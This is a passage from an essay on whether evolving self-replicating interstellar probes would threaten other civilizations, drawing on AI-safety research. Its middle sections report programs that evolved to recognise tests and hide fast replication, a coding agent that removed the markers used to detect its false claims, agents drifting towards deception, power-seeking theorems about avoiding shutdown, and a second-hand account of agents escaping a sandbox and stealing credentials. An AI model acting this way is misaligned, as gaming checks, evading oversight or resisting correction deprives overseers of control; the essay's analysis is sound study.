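4. After enough generations they therefore make up most of the population, whatever the first machine was for.
5. Such a population behaves as if its goal were to spread, which the makers would reject.

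To support step 2, Hendrycks compares an AI that never breaks the law with one that only avoids getting caught. The second AI may rarely break the law, but it has more options, so it does better whenever a crime would benefit it.

Suppose an ordinary probe uses a third of its resources to report home and the rest to build two copies of itself. A faulty variant that has lost its transmitter builds three. If 1% of the probes are silent at the start, the ratio of silent to reporting probes grows by a factor of 1.5 per generation, and the silent ones outnumber the others after 12 generations. If each generation travels ten light-years at a tenth of the speed of light, that takes 1,200 years plus building time.

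Hendrycks refers to a general formula for such changes, the Price equation:

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

In this example z is 1 for a silent probe and 0 for a reporting one, w is the number of copies a probe builds, w̄ is the average of w, and Δz is the average difference between a probe and its copies. The covariance measures selection, and is positive because silent probes build more copies. Here it is 0.0099, and dividing by w̄ (2.01) gives a rise in the silent share of about half a percentage point in one generation. The last term covers everything that changes the trait between a parent and its copy. If repair routines restore the transmitter in a third of the silent probes' copies, this term is −0.01, which cancels the effect of selection almost exactly. To prevent step 3, repairs therefore have to offset the variant's copying advantage, which can be far larger than the original error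 rate.

Selection would push machines much less strongly toward harming other civilizations. The probe that lost its exception for living worlds gains extra raw material only in systems with life. If one system in a hundred is inhabited, this variant leaves about 1% more copies than the others and takes about 460 generations to grow from 1% of the population to half. If one in a million is inhabited, it takes more than four million generations. Both figures leave out chance, which would matter a lot at the edge of an expanding fleet, where a few machines found each new population. But they suggest that selection would remove the makers' mission long before it produced machines that specialize in overrunning civilizations.

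Step 5 also needs care, because evolved creatures mostly do not have reproduction as their goal. *Instrumental succession*, a recent paper on the transfer of agency to AI, describes how natural selection made humans and other animals pursue intermediate goals that serve reproduction. By analogy, an evolved probe might have something like an appetite for nickel. A simple machine would have a habit of moving towards nickel, while an intelligent one might have nickel as a goal and plan how to get it.

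In 1989 the AI researcher Hugo de Garis described how an intelligent machine might come to have its own goals by changing itself. He called an artificial intellect an "artilect", and one clever enough to search for new structures and behaviours of its own a "Darwinian artilect". He reasoned that any machine has some top-level structures that no higher structure evaluates, so if it alters those, it has no higher standard for telling whether the change is an improvement. In biology the standard is survival, and de Garis thought a self-modifying machine might have no alternative. Its "moral circuits" could then change until it no longer felt any sympathy for people. He thought fixed rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics were unsuitable for machines that make random changes to themselves. He also suggested that a growing population of these machines might migrate into space in search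 of resources.

One reply to de Garis is that a machine can judge a proposed new goal by the goals it already has, and reject a change that would make it stop caring about its mission. His argument is stronger for random experiments, whose effects the machine cannot foresee, and for a population in which some machines test changes carelessly. The careless machines could leave more descendants without being better judges.

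### Cooperation

Selection does not always produce selfishness. Ants feed and defend their relatives at great cost to themselves, and in 1964 the biologist William Hamilton gave a rule for when such help evolves:

rB > C

Here C is the cost to the helper, B is the benefit to the recipient, and r is how closely the two are related. For exact copies r is 1, so selection favours helping whenever B is greater than C. A fleet of near-identical probes could therefore evolve to be extremely cooperative.

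But the probes' relatedness to an alien civilization, r, is 0. Cooperation within an ant colony does nothing for the colony next door, and probes that work together would be more formidable than probes that fight each other. Selection can also favour kindness to strangers who return it, if the two sides meet repeatedly and each has something to offer. But a probe that mostly needs rock might find it easier to take it than to trade for it, at least from a civilization too weak to resist. Hendrycks admits that evolution can produce cooperation, but argues that in AI development it would not extend to humans.

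### Who does the selecting

Boudry and Friederich's main objection to Hendrycks is that people control the selection of AI systems. Dogs vary, inherit their traits and leave unequal numbers of offspring, just as wolves do, so both meet the formal conditions for natural selection. But people control which dogs breed, and breeders have made many kinds of dog meek and obedient by killing aggressive dogs or keeping them from breeding. People likewise decide which AI systems to build, copy and withdraw, so Boudry and Friederich regard those systems as domesticated and see no reason why selection by people should make them selfish.

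They add that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", since people also breed fighting dogs and could select AI systems for their skill at killing. They also agree with Hendrycks about what would happen if AI systems "went feral" by copying themselves without supervision and competing for resources.

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels make a similar distinction in *Evolvable AI*, between "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. But they are less confident that breeders would stay in control. In passages that Boudry quotes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, they point out that farmers select animals for traits that hardly affect control, such as the taste of the milk, while developers select AI for cognitive capacity, which could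 close the gap with humans that makes control possible. Boudry answers that chess programs have far surpassed grandmasters without becoming any harder to control. That is a fair reply about narrow programs, but unlike a chess program, a general-purpose agent often has to understand the people who run it.

Müller and colleagues argue in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that breeding can go wrong because breeders judge complex systems by their outward behaviour and so may miss rare catastrophic failures. They concede that the self-copying seen in AI systems so far is "not yet a consequence of evolution".

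The dispute is about AI under human supervision, and Boudry and Friederich's position is much less reassuring when applied to interstellar probes. The makers can breed probes at home and launch only the best, but after launch the probes control their own reproduction, which is Boudry and Friederich's criterion for a feral population. Szathmáry's group recommends that human control over the reproduction of AI remain "absolute and complete", according to his institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, but a Von Neumann probe is designed to reproduce without that control.

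Probes might keep some of the traits bred into them before launch. A reader of Boudry's essay pointed out that feral dogs descend from animals people bred, and are still more likely to lick a person than to bite one. High copying fidelity would preserve such traits much better in probes than in dogs, though selection would still act on any remaining variation. Boudry and Friederich also think it plausible that intelligent probes would direct their own evolution, and say that foresight would then guide selection as it does when people breed animals. The result would then depend on what the probes already wanted.

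Attempts to control a feral population can backfire. Müller and colleagues compare imperfect containment to the heavy use of antibiotics, which favours resistant bacteria. If the makers sent machines to hunt their faulty probes and caught nine in ten, the survivors would tend to be the best at hiding, and they would produce the next generation.

### Experiments with evolving software

An experiment in Avida, a platform for evolving programs, produced something close to programs with goals of their own. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, describes it. Charles Ofria wanted to stop his programs from evolving faster replication. Whenever a mutant appeared, he measured it in an isolated test environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Replication rates levelled off and then began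 to rise again. Ofria had been using the same inputs in every test, and the programs had evolved to recognise those inputs and stop copying, which let them escape deletion.

He then made the test inputs vary as they did in the normal environment. This helped but did not end the problem, because some programs evolved to sometimes skip the tasks that sped up their replication. A program that skipped them half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and could then reproduce faster outside it.

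Boudry and Friederich argue that deception cannot explain how selfishness evolves, because a machine would have to be selfish already to deceive its breeders on purpose. In the anecdote, Ofria's programs had no purposes, but the test killed those that revealed their speed, and that was enough to produce programs that hid it. Still, these programs copied themselves freely outside the test, so they were more like a feral population under attack than a domesticated one.

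*The Next Evolution*, the closing chapter of a history of self-reproducing machines, reports no known serious scientific work on machines that intentionally design improved offspring. Some such work now exists in software. Jenny Zhang and colleagues built the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), which keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, and uses a language model to write a modified version of it. The new agent joins the archive if it still works, and its test results affect its chances of being picked for modification. Over 80 rounds, performance on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

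In a side experiment, the researchers rewarded agents for no longer falsely claiming to have used tools. One agent scored well by removing the markers that the scoring program relied on to detect false claims. Boudry rightly classes the whole system as domesticated evolution, because people chose the benchmarks and no agent reproduced in the wild. But although people had chosen honesty as the criterion, that agent met the benchmark by disabling the check for dishonesty.

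*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) gives a simple model of how this happens. Each program has two coordinates, a level c of real capability and a level d of skill at deceiving its evaluators, and its fitness is the sum of what each contributes:

fitness = u(c) + v(d)

The model also assumes that capability and deception evolve independently, so a deceptive program is as likely as an honest one to design a capable successor. Selection then pushes the contributions from both to the highest level the programs can reach. A design that scores 7 points for capability and 3 for deception beats an honest one that scores 9, and a descendant that is equally deceptive but more capable beats both. This conclusion follows largely from the model's assumption that deception raises a program's score. If evaluators caught deceptive programs often enough, deception's contribution,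 v(d), would fall as d rose, and selection would favour honesty.

The paper suggests that objective criteria could remove the selection pressure to deceive human judges, though not the pressure to exploit the criteria themselves. Probes far from home would have no human judges to deceive, since their success depends on the number of working copies they make. They might still gain by deceiving the machines that inspect them.

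Other researchers let language-model agents revise themselves and watch how their behaviour changes. Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, found that agents could become less safe as they accumulated memories of past tasks, and could introduce security flaws when they created and reused their own tools. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), six language-model agents competed in 50 scenarios and adjusted their behaviour to do better against one another. Agents without guidance drifted towards deception, even where honest strategies could succeed. Some also came to rationalise their deception, which reconciled it with their safety training. The paper presents deception as an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that once most agents use it, a rare alternative cannot displace it.

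Boudry thinks apparent deception in language models is mostly imitation. The models are trained on a great deal of human writing, and produce deceitful text when the situation resembles a story in which someone would lie. He adds that a deployed model's future spread does not depend on whether its lies succeed. This second argument applies less to *Evolving Deception*, where success in competition shapes how the agents behave next, but the first still applies because the models could already produce lies before the experiment began. These studies show agents finding ways to score well that their makers did not want, but none shows agents acquiring a purpose that nobody gave them.

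### Survival and resources as means

Instrumental convergence needs no generations at all. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008, and Nick Bostrom in 2012, that almost any final goal gives an intelligent agent reasons to pursue the same few means. In outline:

1. The machine has some final goal and is good at finding means to it.
2. For most final goals, it would help to survive, to keep the same goal, to improve itself and to acquire resources.
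3. So the machine will probably pursue these things, whatever its final goal is.
4. Its pursuit of them will bring it into conflict with its makers' wishes or with other beings.

The machine may still have the final goal its makers chose but pursue it through a subsidiary goal they would reject, such as taking apart a moon to survey more stars.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a version of the move from step 2 to step 3. They worked with Markov decision processes, which are simplified worlds with a finite number of states. In each state, the agent's action determines the chances of reaching each next state. A reward function assigns a number to every state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

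Suppose an agent can either accept shutdown, which leaves it in one state permanently, or keep running and settle in any of three other states. It cares only about its long-run average reward, so it chooses the state with the highest reward. If four different rewards are assigned to the states in every possible order, shutdown has the highest reward in a quarter of the cases, and the agent avoids it in the rest. With 999,999 alternatives, the agent would choose shutdown in only one case in a million.

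The general theorem uses the same symmetry. For every reward function that makes shutdown best, swapping the rewards produces one that makes survival best, and there are more such swaps when survival leaves more options. Turner and colleagues showed that, in a small example, at least half of the rearrangements of any reward function favour avoiding shutdown. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raised that lower bound to three quarters.

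They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the most reward an agent can collect starting from state s, with each reward multiplied by γ for every step into the future. R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the agent can't change, and E averages over possible reward functions. The factor in front puts the result on the scale of a single reward. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent that can settle in any of n states has a power of n/(n + 1), which is 1/2 for an agent stuck in one state and 2/3 for one that can choose between two.

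The theorem applies to agents that act optimally in a finite world with the right symmetries. An agent that optimizes only for its next step may have no tendency to seek power. Turner and colleagues made no claim about when real AI systems might seek power, and left learned behaviour to later work. "Most" also means most rearrangements of the numbers that define a goal, but makers do not choose goals at random. They train a machine for a purpose, and may well get something close to it.

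### Gallow's critique

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow grants that a superintelligent agent's desires might be random, but still finds much less convergence on instrumental goals than Bostrom does. He argues that vast resources might be useful to such an agent, whom he calls Sia, but that it does not follow that she would try to get them. Being a billionaire would help Gallow pursue his own ends, but he is not going to try to become one, because he does not value the money more than the time it would take. Similarly, if Sia's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as quickly as possible, hoarding resources would slow her down.

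Gallow represents Sia's desires by a function that gives every possible world a number. He spreads probabilities over all such functions and asks which choices in a given decision have better than even odds. He finds that Sia is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve her desires, and acts that give her more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or improving her own mind.

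Gallow's result conflicts less with Turner and colleagues' than it seems to. In their example, shutdown closes off every other option, so avoiding it keeps more choices open, and Gallow also expects agents to favour that. He says this bias may overlap with a bias towards survival in particular decisions. For a probe it often would, because a probe that shuts down at its first star gives up every later one. The case for expecting a probe to seize resources is weaker, since doing so can take time, provoke resistance or be useless for its goal. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what "promoting" a goal means, and that existing accounts do not support the conclusion that such agents would be dangerous.

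This might not reassure probe-makers much. They need a machine that survives, collects metal and multiplies, so they will build those aims in, and nobody has to derive them from random desires. That leaves open what a probe would do when something it was supposed to respect stood in its way.

### Would a machine protect its makers' goals?

Gallow's bias towards preserving desires could help the makers. A probe that wants to explore has a reason to make sure its copies do too, since they will continue the work. It would check their instructions carefully and refuse to rewrite its own purposes. A lineage of such machines would resist the changes that natural selection depends on.

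Centauri Dreams' *Future AI* (2019) raises the question of whether Andreas Hein and Stephen Baxter's "Philosopher" probe, which would design whatever it needed on arrival, could improve itself to the point of endangering its mission or its makers. One reader replied that machines descended from data-gatherers might value gathering and transmitting data above all else, including survival. The earlier example of silent probes poses a difficulty for this view, because a lineage that keeps to its mission must spend resources on transmitters, which a lineage that has lost the mission can do without.

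It is also disputed whether rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that it does not. In their view, an agent is irrational if it fails to take the means to a goal it has, but once it has abandoned the goal, there is no such failure. This seems right after the change, but it is less convincing beforehand, when an explorer deciding whether to rewrite itself can foresee that the rewritten machine will not explore.

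If machines do protect their goals, they will protect bad ones as firmly as good ones. The machines would then have a reason to refuse correction, and the skill to hide that they had refused, if their makers discovered a mistake after launch.

### AI agents that broke into another company

A reader commenting on *What Does AI Want?* argued against Boudry by citing a 2026 case in which AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the comment, the agents stole credentials, took steps to avoid detection and carried on over a weekend with no human involved. The reader concluded that a machine needs no malice to act against people, only great competence at what it is doing, and saw the agents' conduct as a working form of self-preservation and replication. The comment is second-hand,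 so its details call for some caution.

If the reader is right, the agents harmed an outsider while pursuing a task, and hating the company would not have made the harm any greater. Stealing credentials also looks like the kind of subsidiary goal we would expect from instrumental convergence, because access to more systems helps with many tasks. But a single incident cannot show that agents with very different final goals would have done the same. These agents had also been trained to succeed at tasks, so a learned habit of chasing scores could explain their behaviour without any general drive for power.

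Nothing in the account suggests that the agents' goals evolved over generations of copying. The agents acted on tasks that people had given them, and had not inherited a tendency to intrude from ancestors that spread by doing so. This gives some support to Boudry's view that current systems do not pursue drives of their own. It also limits what accurate copying can achieve, since an error-free copy of any of these models would have had the same tendencies in its next task.

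## What counts as a threat to another civilization

The third premise of the case for restriction is that some of the machines would harm those they meet. A threat is a source of probable serious harm. A civilization is seriously harmed if it is destroyed, loses something it needs to survive or recover, or loses control over its own future.

The greater the possible harm, the less probable it has to be to count as a threat. People would evacuate a town over a one-in-ten chance of a flood but wouldn't cancel a picnic over the same chance of rain. What counts as a threat also depends on whether we are judging one machine or a whole lineage, since a large lineage can be a threat even if hardly any of its machines are.

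Hostility, an intention to harm, is neither necessary nor sufficient for a machine to be a threat. A coin-sized probe might aim to kill everything it meets but have no means of doing so. The mining probe that lost its exception for living worlds has no such aim, but it could still take apart an inhabited moon. Competition, wanting the same thing as someone else, is not always a threat either. If a probe takes a comet that a civilization was planning to mine, the loss is serious only if the civilization cannot do without the comet.

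In *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011) sort possible encounters into beneficial, neutral and harmful ones, and divide the harmful ones by whether the visitors intend the harm. Some harmful encounters involve no contact in the ordinary sense, because the visitors destroy humanity before anyone notices them. Runaway self-replicating probes are classed as unintended harm caused by a kind of incompetence, as are physics experiments that go wrong.

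Evolving machines could do harm in at least five ways:

- **Deliberate attack:** a probe built to protect life finds a civilization that is wiping out the other species on its planet, and kills the civilization to save them.
- **Consumption of matter and energy:** probes put so many solar collectors around a star that its inhabited planet freezes.
- **Occupation of worlds where a civilization might later arise:** machines strip the surface of a young planet whose microbes might have had intelligent descendants.
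- **Disruption through information or technology:** a probe teaches a pre-industrial society to engineer diseases, and one kingdom uses the knowledge against its neighbours.
- **Retaliation:** a distant civilization notices the spreading fleet, works out where it came from and attacks the makers.

The risk of retaliation gives even entirely selfish makers a reason for restraint. Baum and colleagues suggest that a civilization which values other civilizations might destroy a fast-growing one to protect the rest. It would have reason to strike early, because the growing civilization would become harder to destroy as it expanded. The researchers therefore advise humanity not to look like it is expanding rapidly. A fleet of replicating probes would make that advice very hard to follow, even if every probe behaved well.

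### Two accounts of harm

On the comparative account, an event harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. On the rights account, an act harms someone if it infringes their rights, whether or not they lose anything. A trespasser who sleeps in an empty house and leaves it spotless infringes the owner's rights but leaves her no worse off. A shopkeeper who draws customers away from a neighbour's shop costs him money without infringing any right. A probe might mine an inhabited system's outer moon without asking and leave behind cures for the inhabitants' diseases. The inhabitants would be better off overall, but the mining might still have infringed their rights.

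The comparative account has a problem when two fleets from different makers approach the same asteroid belt. The fleet that arrives first clearly robs the inhabitants, but its makers can truthfully say that the inhabitants are no worse off, because they would have lost the belt anyway. The rights account avoids this result, but it has to explain what rights strangers have against each other when they share no laws or customs. It also needs some measure of how much is taken, or taking a pebble would be as bad as taking a planet.

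### The questions NASA's team left open

The 1980 NASA study raised but did not answer the question of whether it is right for a self-reproducing machine to enter a foreign solar system and convert part of its mass and energy to the machine's own purposes. On the comparative account, the answer depends on how much the machine takes. A factory that uses a million tons of rock from an asteroid belt like ours takes less than a trillionth of it, and the inhabitants would probably never miss it. But if the factory and its copies doubled their consumption 41 times, they would use up the belt. Whether entering the system is harmless therefore depends on whether the replication stops, which the inhabitants cannot know when the first machine arrives.

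The rights account can treat entering a system separately from taking material from it. Ships may pass peacefully through another country's coastal waters but may not fish there without permission. By analogy, a probe could cross an inhabited system without wronging anyone, but mining there would require consent or at least a good reason to think nobody had a claim to the material.

The study's next question is whether an intelligent species legally owns its sun, planets, moons, asteroids, comets and solar wind. No legal system covers both parties, and on Earth the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim celestial bodies as national territory. But the inhabitants don't need to own their sun to have a right against someone who blocks its light. A farmer who doesn't own a river can still have a complaint against a neighbour who dams it upstream. This right covers whatever the inhabitants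 already depend on, including sunlight and their planet's stable orbit, so their claim to a comet they have never seen is much weaker.

On the comparative account, harm doesn't depend on ownership. Suppose a civilization would have begun mining a nearby asteroid belt in a thousand years and would have needed it to survive. Machines that strip the belt today harm that civilization, even though it has never claimed the asteroids.

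The team also asked whether the inhabitants' intelligence matters, and whether there is a level below which others may invade their system. The comparative account does not support such a level, because any creature whose life can go well or badly can be made worse off. Dismantling a planet that has animals with nervous systems but no civilization would still be a great harm. On the rights account, intelligence matters for some rights but not others. A right to self-government is of little use to creatures that cannot make collective decisions, but a right not to be killed for metal requires much less understanding. Makers should also be wary of adopting an intelligence threshold, because their machines' descendants might apply it to them.

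The study's final question was about technology. A pre-industrial society would not notice if its comets disappeared, but it couldn't move elsewhere or defend itself if the machines came for its planet. An advanced society might depend on its comets and also be able to fight for them. On the comparative account, technology changes which losses matter and how well the victims can limit them. It does not change whether they have rights, just as a person who cannot afford a lawyer still has property rights. Technology does affect consent, because a probe can ask permission from a civilization with radio, but a society that doesn't know what an asteroid is cannot agree to anyone mining one.

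### Humanity's machines as the visitors

Baum and colleagues considered only how contact would affect humanity, to keep their paper short, and called for research on how it would affect other civilizations. Much of their analysis also applies when humanity's machines are the visitors. For example, they expect any visitors to be far more advanced than humans, because a species that can cross interstellar space is ahead of one that cannot. The outcome would then depend mainly on the visitors' goals. If the visitors are probes, their makers' good intentions would matter only if the probes had kept them.

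A civilization with good intentions might still threaten others. Baum and colleagues distinguish selfish civilizations, which value only their own interests, from universalist ones, which value the same things wherever they occur. A universalist civilization that wanted as many lives as possible might destroy another if it thought it could support more lives with the other's resources. A probe with impartial values could reach the same conclusion.

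They also note that a civilization may be divided, so an encounter can change course when power shifts or factions pursue different aims. An evolving lineage would probably be more divided than most civilizations. The inhabitants of a system might meet a probe that keeps its distance and, a thousand years later, one of its distant relatives that doesn't. An agreement with the first machine would not bind the second, and the makers would be too far away to enforce it.

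Baum and colleagues also list benefits, such as scientific exchange and advice on avoiding catastrophes. They don't assign probabilities to their scenarios, and they warn that listing more harmful scenarios than other kinds doesn't make harm likely.

Michael Michaud, a former American diplomat who has written extensively on alien contact, observed in a 2013 essay that for forty years almost everyone who wrote about the impact of contact had assumed that aliens would affect humans. If humans launch probes, they could instead affect aliens, perhaps pre-industrial societies that nobody can detect before a probe arrives. On the way, the probe's artificial mind might change, by connecting data in new ways or through radiation damage, and then make choices its makers would not have made.

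Michaud finds some comfort in the fact that a probe beyond control would be very far away, where it posed the least risk to humanity. But that distance protects only the probe's makers, not the inhabitants of the target system, who would be living near it.

A probe could also do harm while working as intended. Its sensors might not recognise a form of life very different from the kind its designers knew, so it might report an inhabited planet as lifeless, and settlers could follow. Beings who spotted the probe might suddenly feel vulnerable and assume it was one of many. Baum and colleagues are more optimistic about the effects of discovering aliens. They argue that if the mere existence of aliens refutes someone's worldview, that worldview was already false, so the discovery does little further damage. This is a fair point about beliefs, but it doesn't address fear, and a society that expects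 an invasion may do itself serious harm. They also acknowledge that contact with a far more advanced culture could demoralise a society until it collapsed, even if the visitors were friendly.

Baum and colleagues compare a visitor who passes unnoticed to a scuba diver photographing a sea anemone, and class such visits as neutral. On the comparative account, they are right about a probe that only watches, as long as nobody notices it and nobody uses its observations to do harm. On the rights account, the probe can still wrong those it watches, just as a hidden camera can wrong people who never find out about it. Still, an intrusion on privacy is far from a threat to a civilization. A self-reproducing probe is more worrying because it has to mine in order to copy itself, and its copies may do more than watch.

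Planetary protection rules are meant to prevent the contamination of other worlds, and Michaud recommends extending their principle of non-interference to interstellar probes. A probe might, for example, stay out of the atmosphere of any planet suspected of having life. Above all, he warns against giving intelligent probes the ability to reproduce. One reader objected that a human colony is also a self-reproducing machine, and that colonies could become aggressive over time and send out aggressive daughter colonies. This objection doesn't make probes any safer, but anyone who would restrict them because they multiply and change should be able to explain why settlers deserve more trust.

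### Seeding other worlds with life

The closest precedent for releasing machines that evolve is a debate about sending microbes to other planets. In 1973 Francis Crick and the chemist Leslie Orgel suggested that a distant civilization might have started life on Earth by sending microorganisms here in an uncrewed spacecraft, an idea they called directed panspermia. According to Centauri Dreams, Michael Mautner and Greg Matloff proposed later in the 1970s that humans might seed other worlds the same way.

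*Developing Ecospheres on Transiently Habitable Planets* (Gros, 2016) works out such a mission, called the Genesis project. A small probe would carry a robotic gene laboratory to a planet that stays habitable for only a few hundred million to perhaps two billion years, too short for complex life to evolve unaided. The probe would make single-celled organisms suited to the planet and drop them from orbit in tiny capsules, giving evolution a head start of about three billion years. The probe would not reproduce, but the organisms would, and Gros wants them to evolve into something nobody planned.

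The probe would examine the planet and decide for itself whether to start, because seeking approval from Earth would depend on people keeping a promise for thousands of years. Gros sees it as an advantage that people could launch the probe and forget about it, but this makes the quality of the probe's judgement extremely important.

Gros rules out any planet with multicellular life. Plants and animals depend on immune systems that recognise microbes by their chemistry, and he expects organisms to evolve such defences only against microbes they actually meet. Alien microbes might therefore encounter no resistance. He thinks the result would at best resemble one of Earth's mass extinctions, with recovery taking one to ten million years, and at worst kill almost everything larger than a microbe. Baum and colleagues allow for such a disaster but point out that alien germs might be too different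 from their victims to infect them at all. Nobody can settle this without a second biosphere to study. The uncertainty doesn't apply to a mining machine, which could destroy a forest without being biologically compatible with it.

Gros finds the case of a world with only microbes harder. Scientists protect Mars from contamination partly so that they can study any life there, but he thinks this reason matters little for planets that no research mission will reach for thousands of years. The remaining reason is the value of life itself, which is also his reason for seeding. In *Why planetary and exoplanetary protection differ* (Gros, 2019), he remarks that people kill billions of bacteria without guilt when they brush their teeth. Alien microbes may deserve more consideration because of what they could evolve into. But if the galaxy has many bacterial planets, he leans towards allowing more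 complex cells to displace the microbes on a few of them, since this would leave potentially billions of others alone.

That argument depends on the number of seeded planets staying small, but a self-replicating fleet could visit every such planet. If one microbial world in 10,000 would eventually produce a civilization, occupying one microbial world would very probably prevent none, but occupying a million would prevent about a hundred. A mining fleet might also leave nothing alive, whereas Gros's probe would at least replace the life it destroyed with more complex life.

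Suppose a civilization would certainly have arisen, but only in a hundred million years, and a probe prevents it. Neither account of harm gives a clear reason to object, because the people who would have lived never exist, so nobody is worse off and the probe has infringed nobody's rights. For example, a probe that mined the asteroids near Earth a hundred million years ago might have removed the one that killed the dinosaurs, and then humans would probably never have existed.

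Many people would still think that something had been lost. Sivula (2022), in *The Cosmic Significance of Directed Panspermia*, appeals to this intuition with an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Routley. The last person alive knows that all life on Earth will die painlessly after her, and that with some effort she could save part of it. If she doesn't bother, no human suffers, but most of us think she has done wrong. If that is right, an outcome can be worse without being worse for any person. From this, Sivula builds a case for a duty to seed other solar systems:

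1. Earth can sustain life for another 1 to 3.5 billion years, but other solar systems could sustain it for far longer.
2. It is better that life exists than that it does not.
3. Life may be rare in the galaxy.
4. Humanity may die out before it has spread life anywhere.

The duty to seed planets with life holds only if nothing outweighs it. The argument's second premise would count against machines that prevented life from developing elsewhere, so someone who wants to seed planets for this reason should also object to a fleet that strips planets where life already exists.

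Sivula discusses two objections to seeding. One is the danger to native life, which he thinks technology could address. The other, which he considers more serious, is that spreading life may also spread suffering. He argues that someone unsure of the value of extra life still has some reason to create it, because no reasonable view makes creating it bad when all else is equal. But that condition fails if evolution produces more suffering than happiness.

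Soryl and Sandberg (2025), in *To seed or not to seed*, describe the same conflict between theories that value all life, which support seeding, and the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale if sentient creatures evolve. Sandberg, in *Sowing Seeds in the Cosmos*, adds that if suffering outweighs happiness, it is better to leave a planet lifeless. He thinks it may be wise to wait for better answers, but not for too long.

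Preventing a civilization from arising is a loss only if its existence, and the long evolution leading to it, would have been good. The harm is therefore much less certain than that of destroying a civilization that already exists. The case can be different when people will exist whatever the machines do. For example, machines that leave poison in a planet's crust may injure people who dig there a million years later, even though they were not yet born when the machines left.

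If a flyby probe finds complex life on one planet, Gros would put the entire solar system off limits, including its barren planets. Centauri Dreams' *The Ethics of Directed Panspermia* likewise asks whether there is life anywhere in a system, not just on the target planet, when it discusses a paper by McKay, Davies and Worden on spreading life by interstellar comet. As Gros notes, a very sparse biosphere is hard to rule out even on Mars, so a mission would need rules for how confident it must be that life is absent.

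A single factory in an empty system next to an inhabited one, by contrast, would do no harm, because the inhabitants have probably never used that system's matter and have no obvious right to it. But if the factory's copies go on to the nearest stars, they will soon reach the inhabited system. The factory could then be a threat before it had harmed anyone, just as a fire in an empty house is a threat to the house next door.

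### When the victims are machines

A civilization need not be biological to be harmed. The NASA team cited an estimate that perhaps nine in ten of the civilizations that have ever existed in the galaxy are extinct. If so, nine in ten of the replicating machines that humans might find in the solar system could have been sent by civilizations that are now extinct. Such machines might carry records of their makers' history and biology, and of other civilizations they had visited. A probe that broke one up for parts might destroy the last trace of a species.

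On either account, breaking up the machines could also harm them if they are moral patients. If they are not, the loss is more like destroying a store of knowledge than killing anyone.

A machine civilization would be particularly vulnerable to probes that followed sensible rules for protecting life. It might live among asteroids and need metal and sunlight rather than a warm, wet planet. A probe ordered to spare living worlds and mine only lifeless rock would mine the asteroids where the machines lived. The descendants of the makers' own probes could also become such a civilization after enough generations. If the makers then sent hunters to destroy their wayward probes, the hunters would threaten that civilization.

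## How far such machines could spread and whom they might meet

The fourth premise of the case for restriction is that other civilizations exist within the machines' reach, since even dangerous machines can't harm civilizations they never reach. How fast machines could spread depends mostly on rockets and geometry, and people who disagree about almost everything else in this debate accept roughly the same figures. It is much harder to say whether anyone lives along the way.

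### Tipler's timetable

The physicist Frank Tipler used the speed of such machines to argue that humanity is alone. Tipler (1980), in *Extraterrestrial intelligent beings do not exist*, reasoned as follows:

1. A civilization that can send radio messages between stars can also build a self-replicating probe, or will be able to within about a century.
2. At least some members of such a civilization would launch one.
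3. The probe's descendants would reach every star in the Galaxy in less than 300 million years, a small fraction of the Galaxy's age.
4. There are no such probes in the Solar System.
5. So no other civilization of this kind has arisen in the Galaxy.

The figure of 300 million years is based only on the rockets of 1980. A chemical rocket that swings past Jupiter and then fires its engine close to the Sun could leave the Solar System at about 90 kilometres per second, or 0.03% of the speed of light. It would take at least 10,000 years to reach the nearest stars, and successive generations of machines would take some 300 million years to cross the Galaxy. For better engines, Tipler assumed a speed of 5% of the speed of light, stops five light-years apart and a century of building at each. The machines would then take 200 years to advance each five light-years, and about four million years to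 cross the whole Galaxy.

The makers could avoid paying for better engines by sending a slow, cheap probe with plans for a fast one, which it would build at the first star. Tipler put the cost of three slow probes at about three billion dollars, a tenth of what the Apollo programme cost.

Many readers found step 2 hard to believe. In 1982 *Physics Today* printed their replies to a short version of the argument as *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, a set of letters beginning with one from Preuss and Bolin. The astronomer Frank Drake objected that Tipler treated whatever is possible as inevitable. He calculated that launching one probe at a tenth of the speed of light would take as much energy as the United States produces in a century. He thought no society would use that much energy on a probe when it could turn its own polar regions into gardens instead. Tipler answered that Drake's estimate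 was a hundred or a thousand times too high. Another reader, Michael Gerver, thought the chance that any species would pay for results 10,000 years away might be below one in ten billion.

Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) gives the usual reply that one launch is enough. Whether we should expect even one depends on how many civilizations there have been and how likely each is to launch. If there have been a thousand, at least one launch is almost certain if each has a 1% chance of launching, but the odds are a thousand to one against it if each has a one-in-a-million chance.

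### Sagan and Newman's reply

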